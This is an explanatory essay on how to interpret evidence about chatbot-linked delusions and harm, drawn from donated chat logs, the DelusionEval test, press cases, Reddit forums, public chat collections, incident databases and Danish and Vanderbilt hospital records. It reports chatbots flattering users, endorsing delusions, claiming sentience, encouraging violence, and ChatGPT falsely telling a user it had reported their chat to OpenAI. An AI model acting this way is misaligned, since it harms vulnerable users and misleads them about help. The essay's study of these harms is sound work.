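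Each of these figures is the share of messages with some feature in donated logs where the researchers had already seen signs of delusion. The share in ordinary traffic could be thousands of times smaller. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is like these participants and sends ten times as many messages as the average user. These users would send about 0.1% of all messages. If 15.5% of their messages were delusional, those would make up about 0.016% of all messages, even if no other user expressed a delusion. The 15.5% is therefore compatible with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

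The percentages also depend on the language model's judgement. To check that judgement, the researchers had three people rate each of 560 messages, 20 for each code. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the human majority, not far below the 0.613 among the human raters.

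That is less reassuring than it sounds, because half of the test messages were ones the model had already flagged. The 280 drawn at random are more informative about rates. The model flagged 49 of them, the human majority found the behaviour in 25, and 19 were in both groups. Over all the codes together, the model counted about twice as many matches as people did.

The error varies widely between codes, although 20 messages is very little to judge any of them by. For claims of sentience, the model's labels agreed almost perfectly with people's (kappa 0.886). The model flagged 13 test messages as attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, but people agreed with only 4 of those flags, so the published figure for that behaviour, 37.5% of chatbot messages, may be far too high. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages for people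 to read.

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for the most serious codes, suicidal and violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. These confirmed counts are closer to minimums than to estimates, because nobody read the other messages to find any that the model had missed.

### Figures that conflict

Some figures differ between versions of the paper, and some differ within the preprint. One passage reports sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, in more than 70% of chatbot messages, and another reports it in more than 80%. In the preprint, chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases in which a user expressed violent thoughts, according to the text, but in 33.3% according to a chart caption.

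The researchers' summary of the version published at the FAccT conference gives "more than 70%" for sycophancy and 33.3% for encouraging violence, and those are the figures to use. It also reports that chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, so the 17% was probably that figure in the wrong sentence. The researchers calculated the 33.3% from the 82 confirmed messages, looking for encouragement in the three messages after each one. Only two participants sent five or more violent messages. It would be wrong to say that "chatbots encourage a third of violent users", because the 33.3% is a share of messages, not people.

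The paper also gives two inconsistent counts of participants who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot: all 19, and 15. The 15 are those who sent at least five such messages.

### Two people and half the messages

One participant's log has 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and the two largest logs together make up 48%. The five people who each donated a single conversation contributed less than 1% combined.

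A single rate calculated from all the pooled messages therefore mostly reflects a few people. The paper's main figures avoid this problem because they average 19 personal rates, counting each participant equally, although the abstract presents them as shares of messages. Readers can calculate pooled rates from the paper's counts and the message totals in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of nearly the same messages. Those totals are 180,921 messages from users and 209,526 from chatbots.

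| Behaviour | Average of participants' rates | All messages pooled |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 15.3% |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 21.5% |

Pooling messages barely changes the rate for delusions but more than doubles it for romantic interest, because that behaviour was concentrated among people who wrote a great deal. The first column shows what a typical participant's log looked like, and the second shows what a randomly drawn message would look like.

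In the first column, a person who donated 125 messages from a single conversation counts as much as the person who donated 121,415, so one donor's choice of conversation can shift the average. With only 19 people, one more participant could have noticeably changed either column.

### No ordinary conversations to compare with

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages to these users were coded as sycophantic. That figure may not explain what went wrong, because the codes for sycophancy include positive affirmation and restating what the user has just written, which chatbots do all the time. If the figure in ordinary conversations were also about 70%, sycophancy could still be dangerous for some people, but its frequency would not distinguish the conversations that ended badly. The study has no ordinary conversations for comparison. A later researcher could add a control group of other users'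 logs, provided the same annotator scored both sets.

Comparisons within the logs are more reliable, because they at least contrast one message with another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Moore and colleagues mention two possible explanations, that romance may keep people talking and that people who would have talked for longer anyway may be more likely to bring up romance.

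They also write that their participants were only people willing and able to report harm, that such experiences may be rare, and that the logs often leave out part of a user's history. They had no clinical diagnoses or measured outcomes, and they warn against using the codes to decide whether a given log is delusional, since many of the behaviours also occur in harmless conversations.

### Replaying the worst passages

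In August 2026, an overlapping team turned the logs into a test for other models, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They cut 18 users' transcripts into passages of up to 20 messages. They gave a model each passage up to one of the user's messages, asked it for a reply, and scored that reply for 16 of the chatbot codes. For the next reply they went back to the original transcript, so the conversation never included the model's own earlier replies. The test has 677 histories, or 589 after removing duplicates.

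The team picked the passages because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them or, for two codes, because it had discouraged harm. For each behaviour, they started with passages in the top tenth for how often it occurred, lowering that threshold when a behaviour was rare. A language model rated how clearly each passage showed the behaviour, and then people reviewed the best candidates and kept up to 50.

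Most of the original replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the team ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, delusional behaviour fell from 86.2% in the original chats to 50.3%, sycophancy from 62.2% to 35.5%, relationship-building from 67.0% to 36.0%, and facilitating harm from 11.7% to 6.7%.

The team's main explanation is that they had selected conversations for being harmful. Statisticians call the effect regression to the mean. Chatbots' replies are partly random, so the same message can get a good reply one day and a bad one the next. Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of endorsing a delusion in each reply, and each passage contains ten replies. In the worst tenth of passages, it would endorse a delusion in about 56% of replies. Running it again on those passages would bring the figure back to 30%, even though neither the chatbot nor the users' messages had changed.

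In reality, passages differ. Some users' messages invite a delusional reply more strongly than others, so part of the excess should persist in a rerun:

expected rerun rate = overall rate + r × (rate in selected passages − overall rate)

r is the share of the excess that would recur if the same chatbot answered again under the same conditions. It is 0 if the passages differed only by luck and 1 if luck played no part. Selection alone can therefore lower a rate to the overall rate, but not below it. The table applies this to four behaviours, using overall rates pooled from the earlier study.

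| Chatbot behaviour | All donated logs | Selected passages, original replies | Selected passages, GPT-4o rerun | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises metaphysical themes | 40% | 93% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 24% | 81% | 45% | 0.37 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29% | 85% | 37% | 0.14 |
| Restates the user's message | 37% | 75% | 22% | −0.41 |

Selection could in principle account for the whole fall in the first three. But the 0.14 for delusions is suspiciously low. It would mean that passages full of endorsed delusions arose mostly by chance, when a user deep in a delusion surely makes such replies more likely. Selection can't fully explain the fall in restating the user's message, because the rerun rate is well below the average for all the logs. Even allowing for some differences in scoring between the two studies, GPT-4o must have been running under different conditions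 or been a different version.

Moore and colleagues name several differences between the original conversations and the rerun. The original chatbots had hidden instructions from the company (a "system prompt"), had access to more of the conversation, and may also have had access to earlier ones. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, and the rerun used the one from November 2024. The team also could not identify the models that produced about a quarter of the original replies.

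The team tested the effect of longer context on a newer model, GPT-5.4. Adding 350 earlier messages raised its rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%, and adding 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points. If longer context affects GPT-4o similarly, missing context would explain only a small part of its 36-point fall, and selection and the other causes would explain the rest. The team could separate these causes by running GPT-4o on randomly chosen passages from the same logs. If it still did much better than the original chatbots, selection on the outcome could not be the reason.

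DelusionEval is better suited to comparing models, since they all answer the same messages. GPT-5.4 behaved delusionally in 15.6% of replies and Grok 4.20 in about 70%. But DelusionEval includes only passages in which GPT-4o or another original chatbot showed the behaviour. It leaves out situations that GPT-4o handled well but another model would handle badly, so a model with different weaknesses could look safer than it is.

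The percentages also don't estimate how often assistants behave badly in ordinary use. The team warns that the test may underestimate bad behaviour in some real settings, which is plausible for someone months into a delusion. But 15.6% would be far too high for an average user asking about a tax form. The description accompanying Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) calls the data "not a population-representative dataset".

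### What only complete logs can show

Researchers can still learn things from donated logs that they can't learn from larger and better samples. They can survey people about whether a chatbot agreed with their delusion, but respondents may not remember, or may still think the chatbot was right to agree. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who had hardly slept for days and hoped to reach her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her that the door was waiting for her "to knock again in the right rhythm". A doctor who heard only that she had been using a chatbot would not know that it had encouraged her.

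Mehta and colleagues used the order of the messages to study who influences whom. In their model, every delusional message gives a push towards further delusional messages, and the push fades with each turn. For the user's next message:

log-odds of a delusion = baseline + 1.25 × recent delusional messages from the chatbot + 1.01 × recent delusional messages from the user

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and "recent" means that older messages count for less. The chatbot's messages lose half their weight in 0.81 of a turn, and the user's own in 2.40 turns. In a similar equation for the chatbot's next message, the user has a much stronger effect (5.68), but it fades even faster, with a half-life of 0.46 of a turn. The chatbot's own earlier delusions have a half-life of 2.52 turns. Their accumulated effect over a conversation was the strongest influence, adding an average of 1.09 to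 the log-odds, which triples the odds. Users tended to set off sudden increases in delusional talk, which chatbots then sustained.

To test whether chatbots merely echo their users, the researchers refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user, and it predicted the messages much less accurately. This is evidence that chatbots influence users, but not proof, because something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages. An experiment could resolve the question, but the researchers consider one unethical.

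Selection affects this result too. People who chat about strange ideas for months and remain unmoved by the chatbot's enthusiasm have no harm to report, so they are not among the 19 participants. The average influence of chatbots on users is therefore probably weaker than in the model. The influence also varied surprisingly little between participants, perhaps partly because recruitment left out the people chatbots affect least.

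To study heavy users who came to no harm, researchers would need their chat logs, and AI companies hold far more of these than any outside researcher could collect. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases where the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm.

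## Screenshots, press cases and publicly shared chats

Outside researchers can read millions of conversations without an AI company's help, because some users post screenshots or links, give their logs to reporters or lawyers, or chat through free websites that publish what they write.

### From a private chat to a lawsuit

The wider public usually hears of a conversation only after the user has noticed something odd, captured it and posted it, the post has spread, and a journalist has reported on it. Occasionally a lawyer also files a claim.

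The table uses invented numbers to compare a shocking harm with a dull one. In the shocking one, a chatbot tells a man that he is a prophet and must leave his family. In the dull one, a chatbot is always available to talk, and over a year its user gradually stops calling her friends. The table assumes that the dull harm is 100 times as common.

| Stage | Chance of passing (shocking) | Chance of passing (dull) | Shocking cases left | Dull cases left | Dull cases per shocking case |
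|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | | | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| User notices | 80% | 10% | 8,000 | 100,000 | 12.5 |
| User captures it | 50% | 10% | 4,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| User posts it | 25% | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Post spreads | 10% | 1% | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Journalist picks it up | 20% | 5% | 20 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Lawyer files it | 25% | 2% | 5 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Someone who read every post would think the two harms equally common. Among posts that spread, there would be ten shocking cases for every dull one, and among lawsuits there would be 500. No single stage inflates the relative frequency of the shocking harm by more than a factor of 12.5, but together the stages inflate it by a factor of 50,000. Correcting only for journalists' preference for shocking cases, a factor of four here, would still leave it inflated by a factor of 12,500.

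Real cases can skip stages. Micky Small, a writer, gave CBS News hundreds of pages of logs in which ChatGPT told her she had lived thousands of past lives. Reporters also find cases through their own earlier stories. According to the Online Journalism Awards' page on *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Wall Street Journal's coverage of a murder and suicide in Connecticut led to a tip about another death, this one involving Gemini. Lawyers mostly take on clients with serious injuries. Moore and colleagues note that the seven lawsuits two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide.

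### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot shows a few exchanges and usually omits the earlier turns that led to them. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular challenge in which users of Replika, a companion app, gave the chatbot an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. Some reported that it acted out a murder. If a user crops out the set-up, the chatbot seems to have turned violent on its own.

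Screenshots also don't show custom instructions, which a user writes once and the chatbot applies to every conversation. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found in *My Boyfriend is AI* people who saved a description of their companion's style and reused it whenever the chatbot drifted from it. A chatbot's declaration of love may result from such instructions, and a reader of the screenshot couldn't tell.

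A screenshot also doesn't show how many times the user tried before getting the reply. If a chatbot gives a certain shocking reply 1% of the time, a user who asks up to 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting it at least once.

Without the model version, nobody can tell whether the company has since fixed the fault. Links that users create with a chatbot's "share" button are somewhat better than screenshots for identifying the version. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) could recover it from links to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, but not Claude or Perplexity.

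Fabrication and reposting inflate the number of apparent cases, especially when the real event is rare. Suppose ten users in a million get a particular reply and five of them post it, while another ten users make up the same reply and post it as a joke. Two thirds of the 15 posts are then fake. If other people repost each one twice, a search returns 45 posts, or nine for every genuine original.

Readers often can't tell which posts are real. Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats* is a page of extracts from a newspaper investigation. One commenter there suspected that people had manufactured many of the chats. Another replied that a close friend believed he had awakened his AI agents and was solving hundreds of maths and physics problems a day.

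### The Wall Street Journal's search

The Wall Street Journal's August 2025 investigation used 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that people had shared online since May 2023. Reporters reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and found dozens with delusional characteristics. In one, ChatGPT said it was in contact with extraterrestrials and called the user a "Starseed" from the planet Lyra.

Users chose which chats to share and the reporters chose which to read, so these transcripts are not the "random assortment" that Landymore calls them in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*. People share chats for many reasons, such as passing on a recipe or some code. Users who think they have overturned physics probably have a stronger reason to share than those who asked about a parking fine, but users who are ashamed of an episode have a reason not to.

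The search does not show how common delusional chats are, even among shared chats, because the reporters read only the longest ones. Suppose they read exactly 100 of the 96,000 chats and found 40 delusional. The overall rate would be 0.04% if none of the unread chats were delusional, about 0.14% if one in 1,000 were, and 40% if delusions were as common in them as in the chats the reporters read. The reporters could have estimated the rate by also reading a random sample of the shorter chats.

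The awards page describes the project as showing that longer use made delusions more likely. That may well be true, but reading only the long chats could not establish it.

### Two Reddit forums with opposite results

Zhang and colleagues collected all the public material posted from March 2017 to March 2023 on r/replika, a Reddit forum for Replika users. They extracted the text from the images, most of which were screenshots, and obtained 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. The researchers found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 454 (22.7%) of a random sample of 2,000 excerpts. GPT-4o then coded the rest, which brought the figure for the whole collection to 29.3%. The gap is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o probably labelled replies harmful more often than people would have, and the lower figure is safer to quote.

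Users shared these excerpts because they found them funny, touching or upsetting enough to show to others. If harmful exchanges were ten times as likely as the rest to reach the forum, and made up 22.7% of the exchanges there, about 2.9% of all exchanges would be harmful. If they were 100 times as likely, the true share would be about 0.3%, but both ratios are guesses.

Sexual misconduct accounted for 16.3% of the harmful instances, while self-harm and suicide accounted for 2.9%. This may be partly because users complain more readily about an unwanted advance than about encouragement to self-harm.

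Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum with more than 27,000 members, and got a much more positive result. They used a language model to classify 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025. It labeled 25.4% of them as showing a clear net benefit to the user's life and 3.0% as showing net harm.

Members of this Reddit forum share pictures, milestones and advice with others who have AI partners, and someone who regrets such a relationship has little reason to stay. Members' votes also affected the sample, because Reddit let the researchers download only the top-ranked posts. The forum bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, so a member with a delusion about a conscious partner could not openly describe it there. The researchers acknowledge selection bias. They report that 71.0% of posts describe no negative effects, but this figure probably includes many posts,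 such as couple photos, that don't discuss the subject.

The two studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted harmful behaviour by the chatbot, while Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for effects on people's lives.

Reddit users post under pseudonyms, which, according to *Technically Love* (2026), often encourages them to discuss sensitive matters. This makes those who post more candid than they would be in a survey with names attached, but the sample still leaves out people who don't post.

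Not every post reports personal experience. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used language models to code 5,504 posts from eight forums about AI companions. Although the search terms favoured relationships and attachment, only 45% of the posts concerned the user's own relationship with a bot. Counting each post as one user's experience would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

### Open collections of chats

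Researchers who want ordinary conversations as well as strange ones often use public collections.

| Collection | Conversations | How people's chats got in |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | about 94,000 | Users picked chats and shared them with a browser extension |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | Visitors tried out 25 models on a demonstration site |
| WildChat | up to 4.8 million | Users got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to publication |
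| ShareChat | about 143,000 | Users created public links, which researchers found through the Internet Archive |

ShareGPT has the same problem as screenshots. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users selected the individual conversations. People who used the LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat sites chose the website but did not pick out their best or worst chats afterwards. It is still necessary to ask who used those sites and for what.

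LMSYS-Chat-1M came partly from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models head to head. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) calls its interface "gamified" and prefers WildChat as more realistic. But WildChat's users were also unusual. They didn't need an account, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited requests. In an early release, 15.6% of users were in Russia and 10.0% in China.

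Rates of toxic language fit this explanation. Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. People who intend to show a chat to others probably leave out the ones that would embarrass them. But the two collections also differ in countries and model versions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions, so how the chats were selected may not explain the whole gap.

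*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with traffic from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using about 12,000 users sampled at random within each activity level. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat also contains many automated requests that repeat the same template. Copilot's users are not typical of everyone either, but the differences are large enough that a harm rate estimated from WildChat may not hold for an ordinary assistant.

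WildChat is even less suited to studying delusions that build up over months, because nearly 95% of its users appear in only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Some of these users are probably the same people counted again, since researchers tell users apart by internet address and a person's address can change. The assistant also had no memory of earlier conversations, so WildChat can't show the effects of that feature, which the founder of the Human Line Project considers especially damaging.

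WildChat is more useful for estimating how often a model behaves badly. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A language model then judged the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, including failures involving self-harm and emotional reliance. Because the researchers work at OpenAI, they were able to compare the results with rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

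The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of three to four on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11, which is surprisingly accurate for conversations that were two to three years old. Still, for an estimate of 0.1%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. The estimates can separate rare faults from common ones but are too rough to detect a doubling in how often a fault occurs. Errors were much larger for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

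### Incident databases

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures. Editors of the AI Incident Database review submissions, many based on news stories, and decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. The OECD collects incidents from the news automatically. The AIAAIC repository defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes. Harms that nobody writes about will rarely appear in any of these lists.

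Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the AI Incident Database's total as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Such a count is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × chance that a harm is recorded

If use doubled and the chance of a harm being recorded stayed the same, a 55% rise in the total would mean that harms per use fell by 22%. If use and harms per use didn't change, the rise would mean that journalists and submitters recorded a 55% larger share of harms. The total alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

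Public interest in AI increases the number of recorded incidents, but individual failures may attract less press coverage as the technology becomes routine, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Recorded incidents could then fall while harm rises. Past totals also change because the database keeps adding incidents to earlier years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

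The number of articles in the AI Incident Database also depends on a few people's habits. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that very little of what the media report reaches the database, and that one prolific submitter often supplies many of the articles about an incident. One of these submitters described stopping when new articles offered nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of articles about an incident therefore isn't a good measure even of press interest.

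Companies are hard to compare for similar reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analysed 1,901 incidents and linked OpenAI to more of them than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's high count could reflect worse products, more users or more reporting. Such databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to the study.

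In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an apparent sixfold rise. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides, but only six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people. Three others were safety tests, and three were composite stories, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The automated count of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, and nearly all of that increase must come from the composite stories.

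### Failures that publicity found

Public cases are a poor guide to rates, but they can reveal faults that a company's own checks have missed. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that laboratory testing can't find every fault because some appear only when the public uses a model.

One example is Allan Brooks, whose delusion lasted about three weeks and who escaped it with help from Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read about Brooks in the press and then studied his chats in full. Adler found several previously unknown problems, Fortune (2025) reports. For example, ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, and a user who believes this may wait for help that isn't coming.

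In August 2025, the week the Journal published its investigation, OpenAI acknowledged rare cases in which ChatGPT "fell short at recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" and promised better detection. Anthropic announced that it had changed Claude's instructions so that Claude would point out flaws in users' theories. OpenAI had sources of warning besides the press, since it had hired a psychiatrist for its safety team in March. But one user's log was enough to show that ChatGPT had falsely promised to make a report. OpenAI could then search its traffic for the same promise and count how many other users had received it.

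## Clinicians' reports and hospital records

A doctor can examine a delusional patient, question the family and read earlier medical notes, so a clinical report is usually better evidence of illness than a screenshot. Clinics also keep lists of everyone they treat, which can serve as a denominator, but the clinical reports that attracted the most attention didn't include a denominator.

### Sakata's dozen patients

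In August 2025, Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, wrote on social media that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI". AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary* describes them as isolated young and middle-aged adults. Sakata thinks AI may not cause psychosis but can worsen existing vulnerabilities. Job loss, alcohol, stimulants and mood disorders also played a part in some of his cases.

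Calculating a rate from the dozen patients would require knowing how many psychotic patients Sakata treated in the same months. The rate would be 10% if he treated 120 and 2% if he treated 600. We would also need to know how many of the other patients had used chatbots just as much, since he would have had less reason to mention them.

In several of the cases, symptoms seemed to intensify within a few days of sustained chatbot use, according to an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). Psychosis usually develops more slowly, taking about 22 months on average from the first changes to a full episode. Chatbots may accelerate the illness, but doctors are also more likely to suspect a chatbot when a patient gets worse during a week of constant use than when a patient declines over two years of use. Some patients may also have been ill for months before anyone noticed, and started chatting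 all night because they could no longer sleep.

Schechner and Jargon (2025), in *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, reported that by December 2025 Sakata had treated 12 hospitalised patients and three others. The count of hospitalised patients had not changed since August. Either he saw no new inpatients of this kind in four months, or the journalists repeated the old count.

### What clinicians told the New York Times

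In January 2026, the New York Times published an inquiry based on accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Their experiences were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). These clinicians treated many more patients than they described, and clinicians with nothing unusual to report had less reason to talk to a newspaper. The number who replied therefore can't be used to estimate what share of clinicians have seen harm or what share of patients have been harmed.

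One forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento did give a denominator. She evaluated about 30 people in a year for violent felony charges, and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime. That is about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 22%. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores how a newspaper came to report her figures. If the true share were 1% and 100 forensic psychiatrists each evaluated 30 people, about four of them would see two or more such cases by chance. Reporters would be more likely to quote those four than the 74 or so who had seen none. People charged with violent felonies also don't resemble chatbot users in general.

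A psychosis specialist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis was triggered by a chatbot, though he had heard of such patients and had begun asking his own about chatbots. Even if a doctor asked 100 patients and found no cases, the true share of such cases among similar patients could still be as high as about 3%.

Random sampling of clinicians removes one source of bias. The American Psychological Association drew a random sample of more than 19,700 licensed psychologists in April 2026, and 1,242 completed its survey. Among those whose patients used chatbots socially or for mental health support, 36% reported patients becoming dependent and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients, according to epocrates, a medical information service. About 6% of the invited psychologists responded, so those who had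 seen something worrying could still be overrepresented.

The 15%, like the 77% from the same survey, is a share of psychologists, not patients. If each psychologist had ten patients who used chatbots in these ways and cases were spread evenly, about 1.6% of those patients would have had distorted thinking or delusions. With 30 such patients per psychologist, the figure would be about 0.5%.

### The Danish records

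Hospital records let researchers start with every patient rather than only the memorable ones. In a study published in 2026, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard examined the records of all 53,974 people who had contact with the public psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each generated with ChatGPT, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT".

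The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, discussed disagreements and judged that 38 patients had used chatbots in a potentially harmful way. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The other 16 patients had problems such as mania, obsessions, depression or anxiety. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

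The 38 patients are 0.070% of the total, but some of them may not have suffered conversational harm. The criteria included asking a chatbot about suicide methods, which is a sign of distress whatever the chatbot replies. They also included delusions about a chatbot, which can arise without its encouragement. The researchers stress that nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without chatbots.

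The study must also have missed cases, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and the search would not have matched a note that mentioned only "AI", Gemini or Replika. For these reasons, the researchers say that their results don't show how often such harm occurs. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks that notes about harmful use increased partly because staff became more aware of the technology.

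The Danish study has an advantage over most hospital data because the service covers a known population of about 1.4 million. The 38 patients amount to about 27 per million residents over almost three years. This rate is a minimum for potentially harmful use, since it excludes people who never reached the service or whose notes didn't mention a chatbot.

### The Vanderbilt records

Bergson and colleagues carried out a similar study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, with about four times as many patients. A computer searched for AI-related keywords in progress notes from 1 December 2022 to 15 April 2026, and the researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, discarded accidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups:

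| Group | Patients | Of these, in a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis: chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The raters agreed on 86% of their classifications, and a third researcher settled the rest. The researchers classified the chatbot's part in the 28 AI psychosis cases using four roles that Torous and his colleagues had proposed. They classed it as an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. The remaining case fitted none of the roles.

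The 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712 who received mental health care. Bergson and colleagues divided by all mental health patients, so this percentage is not conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, although they describe it that way. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among that 5% would be 0.26%, or 20 times as high.

The Danish and Vanderbilt percentages also measure different things. Vanderbilt's figure includes only patients with psychosis, so the comparable Danish figure is 0.020%, which counts only the 11 patients with delusions. With so few cases, the gap between that and Vanderbilt's 0.013% could easily be due to chance. Both figures may be much too low, since staff at both hospitals may have failed to record most cases.

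The restriction to psychotic disorders also excludes many kinds of harm. In Denmark, 27 of the 38 patients had a main problem other than delusions. The Vanderbilt count could not include a patient who became suicidal or dependent after months with a chatbot but was not psychotic. In its abstract, the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* gives an even narrower rule, that psychosis had to be part of the primary diagnosis.

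Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Those months make up 57% of the study period, so the rate of recorded cases rose from about one every four months to one a month. GPT-4o was known for its sycophancy, which may have contributed. But the number of chatbot users was also growing, and from 2025 clinicians were reading about AI psychosis in the news. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate these causes.

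### How many cases the notes missed

A case appeared in the study only if a patient or relative mentioned the chatbot, a clinician considered it worth recording, and the note contained one of the keywords. If the notes captured one case in ten, the true number at Vanderbilt would be 280 and the rate 0.13%. If they captured one in 100, the rate would be 1.3%.

Many patients don't tell their clinicians that they use chatbots. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed Belgian students who used chatbots for mental health support. Of those who were or had been in treatment, 83% had not told their therapist about it. If only 17% of patients told their clinicians, and clinicians wrote down 60% of what they heard, the notes would capture about one case in ten. People in a psychotic episode may differ from these students.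 Some talk about their chatbot constantly, and others hide it because they believe the hospital is part of a plot.

Sometimes a relative discovers a patient's chatbot use by chance. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department. She had not slept for a week, heard voices and believed that others could hear her thoughts. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. If they had left her the phone, doctors might never have recorded the chatbot in her notes. She also had a mild fever and a racing heart, and doctors investigated her extensively for a physical illness, so the messages alone aren't enough to establish what made her psychotic.

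*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may not reveal what they discussed with it. A note that reads "uses ChatGPT for company" could describe harmless use or a delusion the chatbot has been encouraging for months.

Vanderbilt's count can be roughly checked against the account of a psychologist there, who told the New York Times about seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. The records for the whole institution contain only about 12 cases a year in the period after GPT-4o's release. Either this psychologist saw more than half of those cases, which is possible for a specialist, or many cases are missing from the records. If four colleagues had each seen seven such patients, with no overlap, the true number would have been at least 35 a year, and the records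 would have included about a third of them.

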